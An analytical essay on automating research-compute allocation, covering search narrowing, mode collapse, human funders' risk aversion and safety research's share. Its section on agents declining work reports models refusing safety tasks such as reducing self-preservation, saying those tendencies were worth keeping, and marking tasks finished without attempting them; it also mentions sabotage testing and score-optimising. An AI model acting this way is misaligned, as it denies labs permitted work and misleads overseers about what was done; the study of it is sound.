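A search can narrow for good reason. If adjusting the learning rate really is the best way to improve a model, a good agent should converge on it. The improvement should then also appear on tests the agent wasn't optimising for, but in these loops most of it didn't. By round 300, gains on the loop's own score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as gains on separate tests of related abilities. In the maths task, accuracy rose by 11.7 percentage points on the loop's own problems and by about 4.5 on two other reasoning tests.

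Some loss is normal when a method moves to a new test. To measure this loss, He and colleagues tried 12 edits that published work had already shown to be useful, and on average 93 percent of the gain carried over. With eight edits that exploited only the loop's own score, 11 percent of the gain carried over. For the agent's gains, the figure was 44 percent.

They also ran a random search that picked edits from a list the model had written at the start. It gained about half as much as the agent on the loop's own score, but 74 to 81 percent of that gain carried over. Multiplying the two figures shows that the random search improved the separate pretraining tests almost exactly as much as the agent did, and achieved 81 to 93 percent of the agent's improvement on the other tasks. These figures are rough because each task had only three to five runs, but they suggest that 300 rounds of feedback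 mostly taught the agent how to raise one particular score.

Other evidence supports convergence. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks and found that agents did better when they converged early and explored in a focused direction. The variety of their solutions was not significantly associated with their results. An earlier version, *FML-bench* (2025), had found that among agents using the same language model, more varied ones tended to do better. In the 2026 version, greedy search tended to work better when improvements were plentiful, and broader search when they were rare, which may explain why results differ between tasks. A lab therefore can't tell from narrowing alone whether its agent has gone wrong, and needs a test that the agent hasn't optimised for.

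He and colleagues' remedy, *diversity-aware proposal sampling*, adds three parts to the loop:

- **Category weights.** The agent writes several candidate edits and the loop picks one at random, favouring kinds that are rare among recent edits. A kind that makes up 5 percent of recent edits gets ten times the weight of one that makes up 50 percent.
- **Memory.** The loop rejects a candidate if its description is too similar to that of any of the last 200 accepted edits.
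- **A validation gate.** Every ten rounds, the loop compares the gain on its own score with the gain on a separate test. If the gap is too large, it returns to the last version that passed.

Between rounds 60 and 300, the number of clusters fell by 68 percent in the ordinary loop and by 21 percent with the remedy. With the remedy, the share of the gain that carried over rose from 44 to 79 percent. On a further set of tests that the gate never used, it rose from 41 to 74 percent.

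Without the gate, the category weights and memory raised the share to 71 percent. Since they affect only the variety of edits, this is the best evidence that narrowing causes part of the gap. Making the model's output more random, a common suggestion for increasing variety, had little effect.

The remedy slowed the loop only slightly. On the instruction-following task, the loop took 163 rounds instead of 154 to reach 80 percent of the ordinary loop's final gain, and each round took about 1.4 percent longer. However, these experiments used small models on a single GPU, and the category weights can only choose among edits that the agent proposes, so they can't add a kind of research that it doesn't propose.

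### Rewarding the average idea

The agent in these loops narrowed its search without retraining. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, studied what happens when a lab also trains the model on the results of its experiments. They built a system that turns a written research idea into code, runs it on GPUs and returns a score. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas that score higher. The two tasks were to improve the pretraining of a small language model and to improve a method for training a model on maths.

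The average idea improved during training, with average accuracy on the maths task rising from 25 to 34 percent over 40 rounds. But the best idea in each round showed no clear upward trend on either the maths or the pretraining task. On the pretraining task, the model increasingly proposed either swapping one normalisation layer for another or averaging weights over recent checkpoints. These two simple ideas accounted for 51 of the 128 proposals in the first batch and 119 of 128 near the end of training.

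That left 9 attempts at anything else, down from 77. If each such attempt had a 1 percent chance of a breakthrough, the chance of at least one breakthrough per batch would have fallen from 54 percent to 9 percent.

The scoring rule encouraged this. An idea scored zero if its code failed to run, and ideas that came from longer reasoning failed more often. The model could therefore raise its average by reasoning less and proposing ideas that were easy to implement.

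There is also a more general reason. If a model proposes idea *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and that idea earns reward *r*ᵢ, the expected reward is Σ *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ. This sum is highest when all the probability is on the idea with the highest reward, so nothing in it favours keeping a second idea. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Sinha, Elango and Liu derived how the probabilities move in an idealised version of training:

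d/d*t* log(*p*ᵢ / *p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) − *p*ⱼ(*r*ⱼ − *r̄*)

Here *r̄* is the current average reward. Suppose ideas A and B each earn 1 and idea C earns 0, and the model proposes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so A's term is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10 and B's is 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06. A gains on B even though they are equally good, because the model already proposes A more often. If all rewards were equal, the formula would leave the probabilities unchanged because no idea would be better than average, although Sinha and colleagues write that the more frequently proposed ideas gain even then.

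Sinha and colleagues suggest dividing each reward by how often the idea appears in the batch. In the idealised model, each idea's probability can then settle in proportion to its reward, so two ideas with equal rewards would each get half the tries. But when there are many mediocre ideas, the best one may get few tries. If 100 ideas each earn 0.4 and one earns 0.6, the best would get only about 1.5 percent. Sinha and colleagues tested the method on problems such as molecule design, and no one has shown that it works for choosing research.

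Si and colleagues had more success with evolutionary search, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps a record of every idea and its score. In each round, the model wrote variants of ideas that had beaten the baseline, as well as new ideas that had to differ from earlier ones. The split was even at first, but the share of variants grew in later rounds. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the maths task to 69.4 percent, from 48.0 percent with a standard method, and cut the pretraining time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7.

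A single rare success is enough for this kind of search, because later rounds can build on it. But the search used stronger models (two Claude 4.5 models and GPT-5), so its results can't be compared directly with those from reinforcement learning. Two of the three models also stopped improving early, so keeping a record doesn't guarantee that a search will stay broad.

### From one loop to a whole field

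Narrowing within one training program limits the variants a lab tries, but the lab would lose more if its agents also converged on the same research questions. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five agent designs and five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science. They gave each agent five related papers to start from and told it to propose something novel. They measured breadth as the average distance between the embeddings of two ideas in the same area. The average was 0.554 for the AI ideas, 7.5 percent lower than the 0.599 for human papers.

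Only 10.5 percent of the AI ideas included a research question not found in the five starting papers, while 90.4 percent used a new method. This may explain why agents' work looks more varied when someone else sets the question. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues had two coding agents test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, 20 times each, on data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Codex's methods were as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried about three times as many versions of the analysis. A lab that checks only its agents' methods could conclude that they explore widely, even if they rarely ask new questions.

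The largest study of whole fields is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences and used a language model to identify the 310,957 that used AI methods. Within each science, they repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others, embedded them, and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63 percent smaller for the AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another. But scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations, which gave each of them a reason to keep using it.

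This is an association between using AI tools and working on a narrower set of topics, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation. They found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, which could produce the result by itself. If a field has 100 topics and scientists use AI only on the 20 with the most data, the AI papers will cover fewer topics than the other papers even if nobody has left the remaining 80.

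The study is also weak evidence about AI allocators, because people mostly chose the topics. The tools were mainly older ones for analysing data, such as image-recognition networks, and the study excluded computer science.

AI tools can also broaden a field. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) studied the July 2021 release of AlphaFold2's predictions, which gave biologists hundreds of thousands of protein structures. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one. This fits Hao and colleagues' explanation, since AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none. An allocator might also broaden research by funding cheap measurements in neglected directions, but it would narrow research if it only followed existing data.

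### When labs share a blind spot

One lab's narrow portfolio does less harm if other labs overlook different directions. Suppose each of five labs has a 30 percent chance of overlooking a promising direction. If their choices are independent, all five will overlook it only about once in 400 cases. If all five rely on the same model and it ranks directions the same way for each of them, the chance that they all overlook it is 30 percent. Using different models helps only if those models overlook different directions. If every model overlooks the same 15 percent of directions, all five labs will miss them, even if the models differ in other ways.

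Different models seem to suggest similar research ideas. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four companies to suggest new hypotheses that would extend published papers. For materials science papers, ten suggestions from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct hypotheses, which rose to only 3.6 when the ten suggestions came from ten different models. For biology papers, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1. This overlap is consistent with *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, in which models choosing between two directions agreed with one another more often than expected by chance.

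These counts may be too low because they depend on embeddings. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier study that used a similar method and treated similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs passed that threshold even when the two answers expressed different ideas, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other anyway. The same problem could affect Tang and Yang's comparison if AI ideas follow a more uniform format than human papers.

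Overlap between models could also grow. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites evidence from multiple-choice tests that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. But labs may not need different models to get different suggestions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety of a model's answers. Labs can also show their models unpublished results. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes a system that proposed directions to 24 researchers. Two pairs of them received essentially the same idea, about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. Such overlap tended to occur when the system had only a coarse profile of each researcher. Labs that give their allocators little beyond the published literature are therefore the most likely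 to receive the same advice.

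## Do human researchers and funders allocate better?

An AI allocator that neglects good directions leaves a lab worse off only if the people it replaces would have done better. Most of the evidence on how people allocate research resources comes from biology and medicine, where public funders keep detailed records.

### A million trials in protein labs

The most detailed record comes from the Protein Structure Initiative, a $1.3 billion programme that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran from 2000 to 2015. Its labs worked out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which drug designers use. Zhuo's *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* studied 961,260 experimental trials on 335,553 proteins. In bandit terms, each protein is an arm and each trial is a pull. About 98 percent of trials failed, and only the first success on a protein counted, since a duplicate structure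 adds little.

The labs typically gave many proteins one trial each, then went back to those that looked important or promising. People made these choices by rule of thumb, helped by machine-learning models. The labs trained these models on the programme's shared database to predict, from hundreds of molecular properties, whether a trial would succeed. The study therefore shows how well people allocate with AI predictions, rather than unaided.

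Zhuo reconstructed those predictions day by day and tested which of ten decision rules best explained what the four largest labs did from 2005 onwards. The best-fitting rule scores each protein as

expected reward + √(*c* / (trials so far + 1)) − *d* × (days since the last trial)

where *c* and *d* are estimated from each lab's choices. This is a simple upper confidence bound with a penalty for age. Zhuo fitted it to the early years of each phase of the programme and used it to predict the later years. It gave the trials that the labs actually ran an average probability of 73 to 87 percent, and the ones they didn't run less than 1 percent.

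The longer these labs had left a protein, the less likely they were to return to it. This age penalty is a weakness if payoffs change over time. But the labs never formally abandoned a protein, and they occasionally revisited one years later.

Zhuo also simulated how each lab would have done under other rules. The table shows the change in total reward compared with the rule that best described the lab's own behaviour. It leaves out the fourth lab, whose records have many missing or inconsistent dates.

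| Alternative rule | California lab | Illinois lab | New Jersey lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | +25% | −71% | −65% |
| Gittins index (approximate) | +10% | −42% | −37% |
| Thompson sampling | +21% | −29% | −26% |
| Try each protein once, then greedy | +28% | −43% | −46% |

The California lab would have done better with any of the four alternatives, while the other labs would have done worse with all of them. The study covers too few labs for Zhuo to explain the difference. An earlier version, *Exploit or Explore?* (Zhuo, 2022), estimated that the labs would have produced 51 percent fewer structures and received 57 percent fewer citations if they had not explored. The newer results suggest that the harm from a greedy rule depends heavily on the lab.

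The simulations probably make the labs' choices look better than they were. They score each structure using preferences that Zhuo inferred from those choices, and society's preferences may differ. They also predict which trials would have succeeded using a model trained on the trials that the labs chose to run.

At most of the labs, better predictions would have increased the reward more than a better rule. With perfect knowledge of each protein's chance of success, a greedy rule would have given the Illinois lab 91 percent more reward than its own rule did. When Zhuo added large random errors to that knowledge, the greedy rule lost 61 percent of its reward, while the upper confidence bound rule lost only 5 percent. An AI allocator that predicts results better than people could therefore still allocate worse than they do if it is greedy and its predictions aren't accurate enough.

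People did well here on an unusually clear task. A solved structure is easy to recognise, and the NIH controlled which proteins entered each lab's list. Zhuo didn't model that earlier selection, so the study is evidence about choosing among variants but only weak evidence of how well people choose research directions.

### How funders treat novelty and risk

Funders have to choose among proposals that have no such clear score. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a US medical school to see how reviewers judge proposals. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals on endocrine disease to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

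Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by an estimated 2.67 points, or about one standard deviation. Most of this drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among more conventional proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score.

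This penalty might be deserved. The experiment randomised who reviewed each proposal but couldn't randomise the proposals' novelty. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for topic, length and the applicant's record, but they couldn't rule out that very novel proposals have lower expected results. Even if they do, a very novel proposal could be the best one to try first, like Pandora's risky box.

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examines risk separately from novelty. Azoulay and Greenblatt followed 103,164 cycles of the NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2015 and checked which ones reviewers renewed. They measured risk in four ways, based on the work each grant produced.

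| Measure of risk | Renewal rate of riskiest tenth, compared with safest tenth |
|---|---|
| Results were extreme, either breakthroughs or failures | 9.5 points lower |
| Work disrupted earlier research | 11.1 points lower |
| Scientist moved away from their own earlier work | 6.9 points lower |
| Topic differed from what others in the field studied | 4.0 points lower |

Novel projects, by contrast, were more likely to have their grants renewed. This seems to conflict with the grant experiment, possibly because reviewers accept novelty more easily once it has produced results. These projects had already passed one review and had years of results to show.

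The renewal data are observational, and reviewers may have been right to end some of the risky grants. However, when reviewers renewed a risky grant, later patents cited its publications more often than those from safer renewed grants. This suggests that reviewers held risky work to too high a standard, although patent citations measure only one kind of value.

Funders can choose to be more patient. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. The institute funds people for longer, gives them more freedom and tolerates early failure. Its scientists published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also had 35 percent more flops, meaning papers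 cited less than anything they had published before their appointment.

The study found more hits and more flops, as one would expect from extra exploration. But the institute picks its scientists, so the comparison depends on how well the statistical adjustments account for that selection. Nintil's blog post *hhmi and nih* calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the approach would work beyond a narrow elite. The institute's funding also differs from the NIH's in several ways, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from tolerating early failure.

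### What disagreement contributes

Reviewers in the medical school experiment disagreed so much that differences between proposals explained only 26 percent of the variation in scores. Some of the disagreement came from differences in expertise. Reviewers closest to a proposal's subject scored it about a point lower than those furthest away, which Boudreau and colleagues think is because experts notice more flaws. If only the closest experts had ranked the proposals, the average proposal would have moved more than 30 places out of 150.

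Even random disagreement among reviewers can protect an unpopular idea. Suppose two proposals are equally good, but one loses 2.67 points for being at the top of the novelty scale. Individual scores in the experiment varied with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, after allowing for differences between proposals and between reviewers. If that variation is roughly normal, a single reviewer will still prefer the novel proposal about 13 percent of the time. With the average score of 14 reviewers, the novel proposal will come out ahead less than once in 10,000 cases, because averaging reduces the noise but not the shared penalty.

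An AI allocator with the same penalty and very consistent scores would act like the panel of 14. Its consistency would remove the novel proposal's only chance, even though it would look like an improvement. Noise is an inefficient way to protect good proposals because it also helps bad ones, but funders can also add chance deliberately, as some do with lotteries.

Disagreement also helps when it spreads researchers across different methods. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community often does best if some members work on a method that everyone thinks is less likely to succeed. Suppose ten researchers are working on one problem. Method A can reach at most a 60 percent chance of success and method B 30 percent, and each added researcher closes half the remaining gap to their method's maximum. The methods succeed or fail independently.

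| Researchers on A and B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 7 and 3 | 60% | 26% | 70% |
| 6 and 4 | 59% | 28% | 71% |
| 5 and 5 | 58% | 29% | 70% |

If every researcher joins the method most likely to succeed, all ten choose A. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can produce a better split. Suppose each researcher wants the best personal chance of credit. That chance is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people working on it. With all ten on A, each has a 6 percent chance, and the first to switch to B gets 15 percent. People keep switching until there are seven on A and three on B, which is almost as good as the best split, even if nobody cares about diversity.

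### When everyone reads the same results

Researchers in Kitcher's model know each method's chances of success, whereas real researchers have to learn them. Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, modelled this learning in papers from 2007 and 2010. Each researcher in his model tests whichever of two methods currently looks better, shares the results with some colleagues, and updates on theirs. Communities in which everyone sees all the results settle on a method quickly, but they choose the worse one more often than communities in which each researcher hears from only a few others. Zollman called the useful period of disagreement before a community settles *transient diversity*.

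His example is stomach ulcers. In 1954, a large and widely read study failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it only in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. If fewer people had read the negative result, some might have kept looking.

The earlier pilot example shows why this happens. Direction B yields 1.2 on average against 1.0 for direction A, and a lab that runs one pilot of B has a 42 percent chance of dropping it. Suppose five labs each run one pilot. If they keep their results private, the chance that all five drop B is 0.42⁵, or about 1.3 percent. If they pool their results and act on the average, each lab's chance of wrongly dropping B falls to 33 percent. But all five labs now make the same decision, so the chance that nobody is left working on B is also 33 percent, about 25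 times as high as when they kept their results private.

Keeping results private also has a drawback. If B is worse than A, yielding only 0.8, an average of 2.1 labs would continue with it after private pilots, compared with 1.6 after pooled ones. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) also found that Zollman's effect appears mainly when the problem is hard to learn about, with few researchers, few tests and a small difference between the methods. Those conditions fit a choice between two research directions with similar yields when each test uses 500 GPU-hours, but not a choice among data mixtures that a lab can test thousands of times.

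Many copies of one model reading a shared log resemble Zollman's fully connected community. Zollman found that stubborn researchers, who start with strong and differing opinions, can also keep a method under study long enough for the evidence to improve. Copies of one model lack this protection unless the lab deliberately varies their instructions or information, because they otherwise start with the same prior.

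A single allocator doesn't have to settle early, however. Zollman's researchers are greedy, and restricting what they read makes up for the exploration they don't do. The protein labs published their results to a common database in real time and still explored, because they favoured little-tested proteins. One allocator could also assign six researchers to A and four to B directly, without relying on ambition or secrecy, but it would have to compare whole portfolios instead of scoring proposals one at a time.

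### People shorten their horizons too

Human research leaders also move away from slow directions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes such a change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term programme to understand fully how neural networks work. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards some new ways of describing how models think.

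Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar change a year earlier. Smith writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. So two leading teams scaled back the same kind of long-term work at about the same time, without an AI allocator telling them to.

This isn't necessarily exploitation bias. Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so methods that rely on reading their output may stop catching problems. The team also needs interpretability to investigate cases where models have misbehaved. If the next 18 months matter more than later years, a slow programme is worth less. But if both teams have misjudged how much time is left, few people will be working on the alternative.

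### A better judge can leave more gaps

None of these studies gave people and an AI system the same research budget and compared what they achieved. They show that people habitually mark down risky or very novel work, so finding the same habit in an AI allocator doesn't prove that the lab has lost anything by automating. The human record doesn't justify handing over the decision either, because an allocator can judge each direction better than people do and still leave more good directions without compute.

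Suppose five team leaders each control some compute, and each has a 30 percent chance of recognising and funding a neglected direction. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 83 percent. Replacing all five with a single AI allocator that has a 50 percent chance of recognising and funding it would lower that chance to 50 percent, even though the AI is a much better judge than any of the leaders.

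The result depends on how independently the leaders judge. Suppose they have read the same papers and share the same doubts, so their five opinions count as only two independent ones. Their combined chance is then 51 percent, and the lab loses almost nothing by switching. Before automating, a lab could estimate its team leaders' independence by having them rank the same proposals separately and checking how often a proposal that most of them reject has a strong supporter.

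## Why might safety research receive too little compute?

An allocator's mistakes do the most damage when they affect work the lab can't do without. Safety research is especially exposed because its results often come late and many of its benefits don't appear in any score. No one seems to have published a measurement of whether an AI allocator gives safety too little compute, and Anthropic's figure of 6 percent for one week in July isn't enough to settle the question. The available evidence concerns possible causes of a shortfall, and some of it suggests that automation has helped safety research.

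### Four reasons to skip a good direction

Return to the lab with ten blocks of compute, and suppose that the uncertain direction is a safety project. It succeeds with probability 0.2 and then yields 2 units per block, while the alternative yields a sure 0.5. Trying the project first is worth 7.6 units on average, compared with 5 for never trying it. Even an allocator that plans perfectly will skip the project under any one of these conditions:

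| Cause | When a perfect planner skips the project | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Low prior | It puts the chance of success below about 3 percent | Evidence, such as a trial |
| Late results | A trial takes eight or more of the ten blocks | A longer planning horizon |
| Unrecorded value | The metric records 35 percent or less of the project's value | A better metric |
| Benefits outside the lab | The lab receives 35 percent or less of the benefit | Payment from others who benefit, or a lab that counts their benefits |

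If the allocator's estimate of success is *p*, trying the project first appears to be worth 20*p* + 4.5(1 − *p*), which is more than 5 whenever *p* is above 3.2 percent. A perfect planner therefore skips the project only if its estimate is below that threshold, whereas a greedy allocator skips it at anything below 25 percent. A single trial would correct the estimate in either case, but an allocator that skips the project won't run one unless something makes it.

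If a trial takes *k* blocks, the average is 8 − 0.4*k*, which drops below 5 when *k* reaches eight. Extending the budget from ten blocks to eleven makes the eight-block trial worthwhile again.

Value that the metric doesn't record is a harder problem to fix. If the metric records a fraction *f* of the project's value, a success appears to yield 2*f* per block, and trying the project first appears to be worth 4*f* + 3.6. That equals 5 when *f* is 0.35.

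Suppose the metric records only 20 percent of the project's value. A success then looks like 0.4 units per block, less than the alternative's 0.5. If the lab forces the allocator to spend one block on the project, the allocator will see the 0.4 and go back to the alternative, even though the project has succeeded. The lab then averages 4.9 units, slightly less than if it had never tried the project. Forcing three blocks lowers the average to 4.7. The extra exploration only makes the allocator's estimate of the recorded value more accurate, and that value is still too low.

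A longer budget doesn't solve this either. With *n* blocks, a perfect planner tries the project only if *f* is above 0.25 + 1/*n*, so no budget is long enough if the metric records less than a quarter of the value. Exploration does help when *f* is between 0.25 and 0.35, because a forced trial can reveal a success, after which the allocator will continue the project.

The same arithmetic applies when a lab's metric is accurate but the benefits fall outside the lab. Suppose that five labs would each receive a fifth of the benefit from a method for detecting deceptive models, so that a success is worth 0.4 units per block to each. Each lab serves its own interests by leaving the work to the others, and improving its metric would only confirm that decision, even though the labs would gain collectively from trying it.

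### Choosing among safety proposals

An allocator also has to tell good safety proposals from bad ones. The most direct test of this is TASTE, the benchmark on which Claude Fable 5 matched safety researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time. To build it, Baig and colleagues started with 93 human-written proposals for a research fellowship at Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer what questions might have motivated them, then write 135 new proposals to answer 45 such questions.

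Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher in the other pair 53 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin flip. After the discussions, preferences that researchers were strongly confident in matched 68 percent of the time.

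The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that one confident researcher scored at least two points apart after discussion. That left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores agreed with an estimated 77 percent of the labels. This is an estimate because often no single other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues had to compare scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where someone else had scored both, agreement was 83 percent.

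Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance, and the other models' scores were all within two standard deviations of chance. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it chose correctly on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. A lab that asks for rival proposals towards one goal would mostly be asking its allocator to choose between proposals that answer the same question.

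Readers of the study objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements while the models couldn't. By this argument, the study shows only that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another objection was that the researchers had too little time, about ten minutes per proposal including discussion, and the models had too little information because they couldn't search the web. Nobody ran the proposals, so the labels record experts' preferences and may not match which research would have been more useful.

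Every pair in TASTE consists of two safety proposals, so the benchmark can't show whether models undervalue safety compared with other research. It does suggest that an allocator would often pick the wrong safety experiments. A safety direction would then produce fewer useful results, and a lab that sets budgets by results would cut that direction's share of compute, as happened to interpretability in the example lab.

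### Agents that decline the work

Safety experiments can also go unrun because the agent assigned to them refuses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found such refusals while testing whether models would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put four models from 2025 into simulated jobs as research assistants at a leading AI lab and gave them opportunities for sabotage.

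They found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but all the ones people reviewed were false alarms. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 didn't show the same pattern.

The refusals depended mainly on the purpose of the research. Both models refused ordinary tasks, such as improving another model's maths, much less often than tasks such as reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself or to report wrongdoing to outsiders. They sometimes said that these tendencies were worth keeping. They also objected to taking part in their own training and to making broad changes without human approval, objections a lab might want its models to raise.

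When the models worked without a user, they often marked tasks as finished without attempting them. A lab that only counted tasks marked as finished would believe it had run safety experiments that never took place.

Souly and colleagues chose research aims that had provoked unusual behaviour in earlier tests, so ordinary safety work should meet fewer refusals. Newer models may also behave differently. But Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help the researchers format the text of the study's scenarios, on the grounds that the research involved deception or harmful capabilities.

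Refusals by AI agents can change how compute is divided among research directions even if the allocator values every direction correctly. Suppose agents refuse 40 percent of the example lab's interpretability tests and 5 percent of its other tests, and the lab fills the empty slots with tests in the same proportions as those the agents accepted. Interpretability's share of compute falls from 15 percent to 10 percent. If the lab then sets each month's shares in proportion to the previous month's useful results, interpretability's share falls to about 1 percent after six months. Unless the lab logs refusals separately from failed experiments, interpretability will appear to have stopped producing useful results.

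Filters added by a model's developer can have a similar effect. Anthropic limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help with developing frontier language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that the line between this work and much technical safety research is extremely blurry, so the filter would probably catch some of both. At first, the model gave worse answers to filtered requests without telling users. After a backlash, Anthropic began openly sending these requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, as reported in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Since that change, researchers at least know that a poor result may be due to the weaker model.

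### What automation has done for safety

The best evidence on the other side comes from two studies in which agents did safety research themselves. In one, the April 2026 experiment on supervising a strong model with a weak one, agents recovered 97 percent of the performance gap, while two people recovered 23 percent. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. Automation helped correct these low expectations because trials took few enough resources to run in directions that people would have skipped.

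People still had to steer the agents toward different ideas. Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own answers, and made much less progress.

In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five agents worked on ten known failures, including deception, flattery of users and leaking private information. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one GPU, and received scores on several safety benchmarks. The best-scoring method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing worked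 on larger models too.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer comparison, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well.

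The agents also used little compute. For each of the ten failures, 150 half-hour attempts take 75 GPU-hours of training, so all ten take 750. That equals one and a half of the example lab's typical tests, not counting the compute for evaluation and for running the agents. A small share of compute may therefore be enough for this kind of safety work.

In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data scored 65 percent on a safety audit, while the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that same audit, which covered only the ten failures.

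### Would compute follow the benchmarks?

Both studies had a score to optimise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that this made the April problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They also warn that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so safety could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

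*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *crisp* tasks, where experts can verify success, from *fuzzy* tasks, which lack clear criteria, and explains why safety research has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research. A capabilities researcher can usually measure the property they want to improve. A safety researcher wants to know whether a powerful model will misbehave once people rely on it, and can't safely find out by trying. They have to use substitutes, such as tests on weaker models, and judge how much those substitutes reveal.

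People can easily check some fuzzy tasks, but on others their judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues put allocating resources among research directions in the second group. A manager who reviews an allocator's choices may therefore approve its mistakes.

Their paper is about misleading safety assessments and doesn't study how compute moves, but their distinction between crisp and fuzzy work suggests what could happen inside a safety budget. Suppose a lab divides its safety compute equally between crisp and fuzzy work of equal value, but its metric records all the value of the crisp work and only a third of the value of the fuzzy work. If the lab resets the shares each month in proportion to recorded value, fuzzy work's share falls from 50 percent to 25, then 10, then 4. Safety's total share needn't change, so reserving compute for safety as a whole wouldn't prevent this.

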